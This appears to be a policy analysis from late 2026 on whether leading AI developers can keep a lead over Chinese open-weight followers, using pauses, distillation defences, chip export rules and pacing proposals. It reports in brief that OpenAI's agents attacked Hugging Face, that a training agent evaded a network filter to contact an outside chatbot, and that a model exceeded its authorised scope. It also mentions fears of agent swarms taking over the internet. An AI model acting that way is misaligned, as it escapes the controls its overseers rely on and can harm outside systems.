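OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work without waiting for anyone else. On 18 August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

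OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. By late November, Artificial Analysis was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had evidently resumed at least some of the paused work.

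These pauses show that a leader can hold back for a few weeks while its competitors continue, but they are weak evidence about a lasting norm. Both companies had just had embarrassing failures with their own systems, so caution was also in their commercial interest, and a few weeks is too short for many customers to leave. The pauses concerned how the companies train and test models, and none required a customer to approve an agent's actions, although holding back a model that exceeds its authority serves a similar purpose to an autonomy norm.

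### Moonshot holds back hacking skills

Followers sometimes show restraint. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the text and practice environments it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push AI's hacking ability past its current limits.

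On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company had verified the results when The Indian Express reported them. The released model also still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot may have been anticipating a rule, because the Chinese government had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier.

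Moonshot gave up little that ordinary buyers would pay for. The wholesaler has no use for a model that breaks into other companies' systems, but it might well pay for one that orders stock without asking. A follower that trained its model to request approval would risk losing the customers who had come to it to avoid that step. Moonshot's decision shows that a norm can spread beyond the leading group when followers lose few sales by adopting it, but it is much weaker evidence that a norm would spread if it made the product less convenient.

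### How fast are buyers moving?

The models above depend heavily on how quickly customers switch. Switching is clearest on OpenRouter, where developers can change AI models in a moment. According to a 2025 report by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as relayed in ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, closed models had about 70% of use, while Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% at their peak.

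Closed models led open-weight models on OpenRouter by 60% to 40% in March 2026, but by mid-June the split had reversed, according to *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), which compiles OpenRouter's daily figures for the ten largest developers. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in late April. If they caused most of the shift, OpenRouter's users took about two months to adopt them. NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens* later reported that the seven most-used models on OpenRouter all had open weights.

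But OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a secondary source, reports that OpenRouter handles only 1% to 2% of the world's language-model tokens and attracts people who favour open models. The investor Tunguz, who also uses OpenRouter's data, notes that open models remain a fraction of overall use. Token counts also give heavy weight to cheap, high-volume jobs.

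Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, reported in July 2026 that open models accounted for about a third of use but only 4% of revenue. If both figures describe the same market, closed models bring in about 12 times as much revenue per unit of use. This gap overstates the leaders' hold on customers, because a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines pays no model provider. The usage figure may also be out of date, since it matches OpenRouter's split in late 2025. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

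The leaders' sales have kept growing. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026. But annualised revenue extrapolates a full year's sales from a shorter period, and a company in a fast-growing market can sell more while losing share. Sales up to August also can't show whether customers will stay, because open models became a real alternative for agent work only in the summer of 2026. According to the same analysis, hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in 2025.

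A survey of developers gives a better idea of who moves slowly. SlashData, the research firm that ran it for Mozilla in May 2026, found that 79% of developers adding AI to their applications used open models and 71% used closed ones. But only 51% of those using open models had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models. The gap depends almost entirely on the size of the firm:

| Share of users running the models in production | Closed models | Open models |
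|---|---|---|
| Small businesses | 54% | 53% |
| Large enterprises | 73% | 57% |

A small wholesaler may therefore switch almost as soon as a good alternative appears, while a large retailer takes much longer. Developers reported trouble with deployment, scaling and maintenance, all of which a hosting company could ease. The survey counts developers instead of money or tasks, and it doesn't measure how many months a switch takes. The sample size is also unclear, since it is 1,494 developers in Carey (2026), *Mozilla Report*, but "950+" in Mozilla's announcement.

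Lower prices encourage customers to switch, but the size of the price gap depends on which models are compared. Tom's Hardware reports that leading open models cost 30% to 60% as much as closed models that score a few points higher on Artificial Analysis' index. Tunguz (2026) calculates that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, though the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. In the $100 task, the follower's lower price saves the wholesaler $2, and removing the reviewer saves $8. The wholesaler could switch to the follower to save the $2 and still keep its employee in charge.

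The market figures are all weak evidence about the norm because they measure customers changing suppliers, which customers can do without giving up human approval of the model's actions. The developers in Mozilla's survey ranked cost and privacy as their top reasons for choosing a model, and many buyers also cared about licence terms and ownership. None of these sources reports buyers leaving a closed model because it asked for permission too often.

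## Can the leading group gain more time?

The leading developers can probably gain a few months on Chinese followers. Their most promising option is to block distillation while the US government restricts the chips those followers rent. Reports from November 2026 suggest that both measures have begun to work. Holding back new models or slowing research would mainly delay more capable agents and give buyers little extra time to get used to a norm once those agents are on sale. No measure restores the lead on jobs that a downloadable model can already do, such as the wholesaler's routine orders.

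### How much do Chinese developers gain by following?

In December 2026, ChinaTalk published an analysis of whether Chinese developers would keep their pace if US developers slowed down. It starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have been about seven months behind US models on average. It suggests adding two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out.

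ChinaTalk calls the benefit of following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. It includes distillation, buying older training material cheaply, reading about promising techniques and stealing secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow US work.

The second figure is less reliable than the first. It adds the present gap to the 6.5 months IFP attributes to distillation. Those 6.5 months are half of the 13-month lead IFP started from, so the sum comes back to roughly 13 months and doesn't confirm that lead. The author suspects that drafting as a whole saves somewhat more than 6.5 months.

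ChinaTalk then considers two ways of slowing down. In one, new rules restrict what US developers can work with, for example by limiting their computing power or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. In the other, developers keep building at full speed but delay each new model's release for longer safety tests. ChinaTalk thinks this would probably preserve the real gap and might even widen it.

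### Delaying public release

The case for release delays is that followers can't learn from a model they can't use. If learning from US models saves Chinese developers about six months, and US developers hold back their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose roughly six months of new models to learn from.

A simple calculation tests this. Suppose a follower can reach a given capability in two ways. Working alone, it gets there 13.5 months after the leader finishes training. By drafting, it gets there 6.5 months after the leader's public release. If it takes the faster route and the leader holds the model for h months, the follower arrives after

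min(13.5, h + 6.5)

months. The lag that buyers see is this figure minus h.

| Leader's hold before release | Follower arrives after the leader's training ends | Lag after public release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 5 months | 11.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 months | 13.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 11 months | 13.5 months | 2.5 months |

ChinaTalk's claim holds up here. The real gap grows with the hold up to seven months, then stays constant. But the lag after release never grows, and beyond seven months it falls by a month for every extra month of delay. Buyers would get the new agent later, and the wait between its release and a follower's equivalent would be no longer, or even shorter.

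A hold can still help establish a norm for new kinds of work. If next year's agent can negotiate a supply contract, its developer will know this before anyone can buy it. If the developer tells regulators and insurers, an eight-month hold instead of a two-month one could give them five more months to write a rule before a follower's version arrives. The extra time helps rules more than habits, because buyers can't form working habits around an agent they don't have.

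Real followers would mix the two routes and pick up some methods before a release, so the gap would probably grow by less than in the table. But they would also lose knowledge of what to build, which the table leaves out. AI Under Heaven cites a source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT.

The greater difficulty is that nearly every developer with a strong model has to take part. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because data from Anthropic and OpenAI has become harder to get. If only Anthropic and OpenAI held back their models, followers would likewise turn to Google's and Meta's, and so would customers who didn't want to wait. ChinaTalk accepts that delays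 would cost US laboratories money, but says that the lost revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones.

### Blocking distillation

A developer can fight distillation without anyone else's agreement. According to ChinaTalk, customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can no longer see a model's complete reasoning. Both companies also screen requests automatically for signs of distillation, and they check any reasoning that a customer sends back. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has also begun to charge for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation, which makes failed attempts expensive.

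Anthropic reports early evidence that these measures cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both figures come from the companies themselves, without an outside check.

Even a 90% cut in the messages followers collect may leave them with plenty of data. The five Chinese firms that Anthropic accused in September had been collecting about 36 million messages a month. A 90% cut would leave them 3.6 million a month in total, and a 99% cut would leave 360,000. DeepSeek's distillation experiment on a small model used only 800,000 examples. Those examples came from DeepSeek's own best model and were worth much more than typical intercepted messages, and matching a frontier model takes far more data. Still, the comparison suggests that the difference between a 90% cut and a 99% cut matters a great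 deal.

Followers can also get around the defences. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when they trained on the reconstructions. The defences are probably weakest for agents, the kind of model that matters most here, because their actions remain visible even when their reasoning is hidden. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences.

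The measures may cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times. Even if they gain the company some months, they could strengthen a rival in the long run, because a follower that can't copy has to learn to do without copying.

Chinese critics object that the US is criminalising normal practice. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that US companies have relabelled as theft and a security threat. According to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, China now argues that a ban would be an unfair trading practice. The objection has some force against a general ban, because leading developers routinely distil their own models, but less against a company that closes fraudulent accounts.

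### Restricting rented chips

Until November 2026, US export controls mostly concerned where chips went, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Thailand or Malaysia that it couldn't import. The US Commerce Department closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre gives a company with Chinese headquarters, or a Chinese parent, more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

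The rule is designed to limit evasion, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It counts access through intermediaries, adds up capacity across data centres that share workloads, and applies to chips already installed if the operator later starts renting them to a covered company. Exporters must keep records of the checks that a data centre makes on its customers. Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with exceptions for qualifying US companies. According to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), officials will decide on licences case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban.

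The Business Times gives the best evidence of delays, though its sources are anonymous. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. One source attributed the delay partly to better defences against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot trains on rented chips, mostly abroad. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all foreign computing power, and Kimi K4 could slip to about mid-2027.

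The chip rule can't have caused much of the GLM-5.5 delay, because it took effect only in the second half of November, and operators that were already renting out the computing power it covers have 90 days to get a licence. Distillation defences are the more likely cause so far. The forecast for Kimi K4 depends on a condition that Moonshot is trying to avoid by renting in Europe and approaching Chinese chipmakers. The rule applies worldwide, so large rentals in Europe would also need licences. Chinese chips are much slower. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops in a low-precision format, compared with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin R200.

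If Moonshot's interval did double from six months to 12, buyers who depended on its models would wait an average of three months longer for a given capability. But other developers would partly fill the gap. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in late November, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size.

Cloud companies lose some customers because of the rule, and Tom's Hardware reports excess computing capacity in Asia as a result. The rule restricts Chinese companies' access to computing power, not the use of their models, so hosts can still run Kimi K3 for customers in the US or Europe. A wholesaler that already uses a Kimi agent can keep it, since the rule can only delay the next Kimi model.

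### Where does the nine-month estimate come from?

After these reports, Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind if defences against distillation hold their developers back further. The article gives no source for that figure. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It also cites Epoch AI's finding of a six to seven month gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but that finding was only about hacking.

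An estimate of nine months could be based on Saif Khan's view, reported by the Hindustan Times, that the gap could almost double without distillation. Doubling 4.5 months, the middle of Mozilla's range, gives nine. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, also gave a range of six to nine months, according to 80,000 Hours, but he was describing the existing US lead. Nine months is therefore a reasonable guess about the future rather than a measurement.

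The measured gap was much shorter, at 64 days by Raschka's method, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives 93 days, but this seems to be a misreading of Raschka's later figure for 3 December.

It is too early to conclude from Kimi K3.1 Pro that US laboratories gained nothing by restricting access to their best models, as *Čínské překvapení* in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny did. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026), so Moonshot didn't have to repeat the first and largest stage of training. Moonshot announced it almost four weeks before the chip rule took effect, and may have collected useful data before the defences tightened. GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will be better tests because both need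 large new training runs.

Holding back Chinese developers would add only limited time to the lag. On Raschka's figures for 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every Chinese model disappeared, the lag would grow by those 84 days. Meta and Amazon can buy all the chips they want, and no export rule stops them from publishing weights.

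### Slowing the frontier itself

The proposals to "pace the frontier" for safety would shorten the lead unless followers slowed down too. The size of the reduction depends on how lead time grows with computing power. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability needs several times more computing power than the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its computing power loses less ground than one might expect.

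The table uses the earlier formula for compute gaps, with required compute falling 13-fold a year. It shows what happens if US developers give up part of a 16-fold advantage, under two assumptions about what followers gain from drafting.

| US compute relative to Chinese | Lead from compute alone | Lead if drafting recovers half of it | Lead if drafting always saves 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
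| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.7 months | 4.9 months | 3.2 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.2 months | None |

If US developers gave up half their compute, they would keep most or about half of their lead, which fits ChinaTalk's conclusion. If they gave up three-quarters, the result would depend entirely on how drafting works. The third column is probably more accurate, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader. The table shows leads after both sides have adjusted, which would take some time.

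Parrack makes a more confident case for pacing in his October 2026 analysis for Forethought, a research group. By pacing he means running research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that labs spend on it, while they keep selling and using AI. He argues that the US can accept this slowdown because its main advantage over China is about nine times as much AI compute, rather than its models' lead of a few months.

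He argues in part that working at full speed saves less time than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays. It would also give laboratories time to protect their weights and methods from spies. He thinks the US lead is largely an illusion without that protection.

Parrack estimates that one leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. These estimates imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. A US laboratory that had used up some of its lead on safety could then match Chinese research speed with a fraction of its chips, or use more of them to pull ahead again. If the US had 9 units of compute to China's 1, China put half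 of its compute into research, and a US laboratory matched that amount, the US would have 8.5 units left for running AI against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much.

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while competing US companies cannot. If four US laboratories divided the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have 2.25 times as much compute as a fully pooled Chinese programme, and by the square-root rule its research would go 1.5 times as fast. That is a smaller advantage than the headline ratio suggests. Another objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. If the national ratio fell to four to one, each of the four laboratories would have no advantage over a pooled rival. The safety of pacing therefore depends on the chip controls, and the November rule makes pacing somewhat safer.

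The remaining objection is that the US could lose its lead by accident. More compute would help it catch up if it noticed in time. Chinese developers tend to release models soon after finishing them, so the US would probably notice in time unless they started holding models back.

But Parrack is asking what the US can tolerate, and he is willing to accept near-parity in models as long as the US can run more of them. A norm that binds only the leading group, however, stops working at near-parity.

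Pacing gives people longer to prepare for jobs that no agent can do yet. If the leaders' time horizon doubles every four months, a job that needs four times the present horizon becomes possible in eight months. If pacing made each doubling take eight months, the job would become possible in 16. Followers who depend on drafting would slow down as well. But once a leader's agent could do the job, a follower's agent would be able to do it after about the same delay as now, or a shorter one.

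### The two pacing essays and the lead over China

Amodei wrote the first "We Must Pace the Frontier" essay in September 2026 because he believed that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and because he was alarmed by an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. The essay proposes embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then with authoritarian governments as far as compliance can be verified. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

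He says that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice the US lead. But, as Kumari notes, he acknowledges that the size of the lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow down by themselves.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns the plan into an outline for legislation. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing itself. Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the US to pursue safety talks with China while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei responds to the worry about China by saying the US has other ways to hold it back, and that he backs three bills for this purpose: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

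Combining chip controls with pacing is at least consistent, since the controls would provide the time that pacing uses up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made a related argument in 2025, that safety rules would use up little of a roughly tenfold US advantage in compute. But none of Amodei's five elements concerns when a customer's agent must ask for approval. The extra time would go to testing and aligning models, and it would help establish an autonomy norm only if someone used some of it for that purpose.

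The plan is far from having political support. According to Alberto, Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook". IFP proposes groundwork that doesn't require either government to slow down yet. The two countries would use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities, and would prepare ways to verify compliance. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government in July to build the capacity to pace AI development.

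### Restricting open releases and hosting

A ban on publishing the weights of strong models would lengthen the lag more directly than anything else, if every country with a strong developer adopted it. A US ban alone would stop Meta and Amazon but not Moonshot. The US could also forbid American hosting companies from running Chinese models. Most small firms can't run a model of Kimi K3's size themselves, so this would push them back to closed models or to American open-weight ones.

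Many US companies oppose early restrictions on open-weight models. In late July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, 25 companies signed an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on these models, which it said would drive innovation abroad and leave the field to China, according to a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic didn't sign, and Amodei later defended its position in a blog post. OpenAI and Google are two of the three developers that supply most agents, so the leading group is unlikely to push for early restrictions together.

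Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, extends the argument to pacing. He argues that a country can win the AI race by owning the open model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan endangers both. Inspections, release tests and withdrawal by the owner all require someone to stay in charge of the model, which open weights make impossible. China already leads in open models. Leavy cites three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months, and about 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast.

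Anthropic replied, according to the Hindustan Times, that Chinese developers were releasing near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse, and that models this advanced endanger national security. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion doubted that the US could fully stop distillation, and preferred to make it hard for Chinese developers to do the rest of their training or to serve their models globally. These arguments are about weapons and hacking, so it is easier to use them to justify restricting a model that can break into a power company than a model that orders stock.

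Restrictions would also cost ordinary buyers money. Inc. Russia reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a fifth as much per token as Claude Fable 5.1, and that the crypto exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending when it moved to Kimi and GLM.

China may restrict open releases before the US does. Inc. Russia reports that exporters of some Chinese AI technologies, including open-weight models, have had to register since 16 October. Weights that were already public are exempt, as are models available only through an online service. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days later, so registration evidently isn't a ban. An earlier Trivium China Podcast episode discussed reported talks about export controls between China's commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Trivium's analysts think a major security incident could turn Beijing against open releases. That could lengthen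 the lag suddenly, and neither the leading group nor Washington would control the timing.

### Who benefits from a longer window?

Chinese state media see the effort as an attempt to close the market. After Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's first essay, China Daily compared the three companies' proposed coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily as saying that the aim was to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic.

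Amodei can answer that his plan ends with global coordination, and that China Daily also calls for cooperation on risks neither country can manage alone. Chinese standards officials also say that AI needs monitoring because it may escape human control. But inviting China to talks while tightening chip controls gives China a reason to suspect the invitation. Anthropic openly connects the two. In its preferred scenario for 2028, the US defends its lead in compute, democracies set the rules for AI, and the US lead makes engagement with China on safety most likely to succeed.

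In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts the value of a lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it has to be and how a slightly better model would produce military dominance. The same questions apply to norms. A six-month lead in agents helps establish an autonomy norm only if the leaders use those months to do so.

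The leading companies' record gives some reason for doubt. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026 and made automated checks the default in Claude Code in August, while it was among the leaders and no follower had taken its customers. More time would also give a few companies higher profits and more political influence, whether or not they kept any promise about human control. If they then dropped the norm, buyers would have fewer alternatives, including fewer with stricter controls.

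The best reply is that outsiders can attach conditions to the extra time. Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies and a federal law that leaves states free to go further, and he says society must have a say in how people use AI. Such laws would make the companies' good intentions matter less. But they don't exist yet, while the chip rule and the distillation defences do, so for now the companies are gaining time without these conditions.

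### Using the time to adapt

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that governments can't keep a capability in a few hands for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls so quickly. Seriously trying, she says, would require intrusive control over computing and software. But there is always some delay between the first developer reaching a capability and almost everyone having it. Toner calls this delay the adaptation buffer and thinks society should use it to prepare for wide access.

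She was writing about misuse, such as help with biological weapons, where preparation could mean better screening of DNA orders. The idea also applies to agents that act without approval. The wholesaler's suppliers could confirm unusually large orders with a person, its bank could hold large payments started by software, and its insurer could ask for a log of everything the agent did. These checks are an alternative to getting every developer to keep an approval step, and they don't depend on which model the wholesaler uses or on whether the leading developers keep their word.

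Suppliers and banks would have to pay for precautions against other people's agents, and some would adapt too slowly. A business can easily bear the loss from a mistaken stock order, but an agent that deletes a hospital's records may do its damage before anyone has adapted. People also can't prepare for abilities they don't know about, so if a developer keeps a model secret for eight months and tells nobody what it can do, they can start adapting only when it is released.

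For that reason, a release delay does more to help society adapt than to help developers set a norm. In the table above, lengthening the hold from two months to eight left buyers slightly less time before a follower arrived. But banks, suppliers and regulators who learned of the capability when training ended would have 13.5 months to prepare instead of 8.5.
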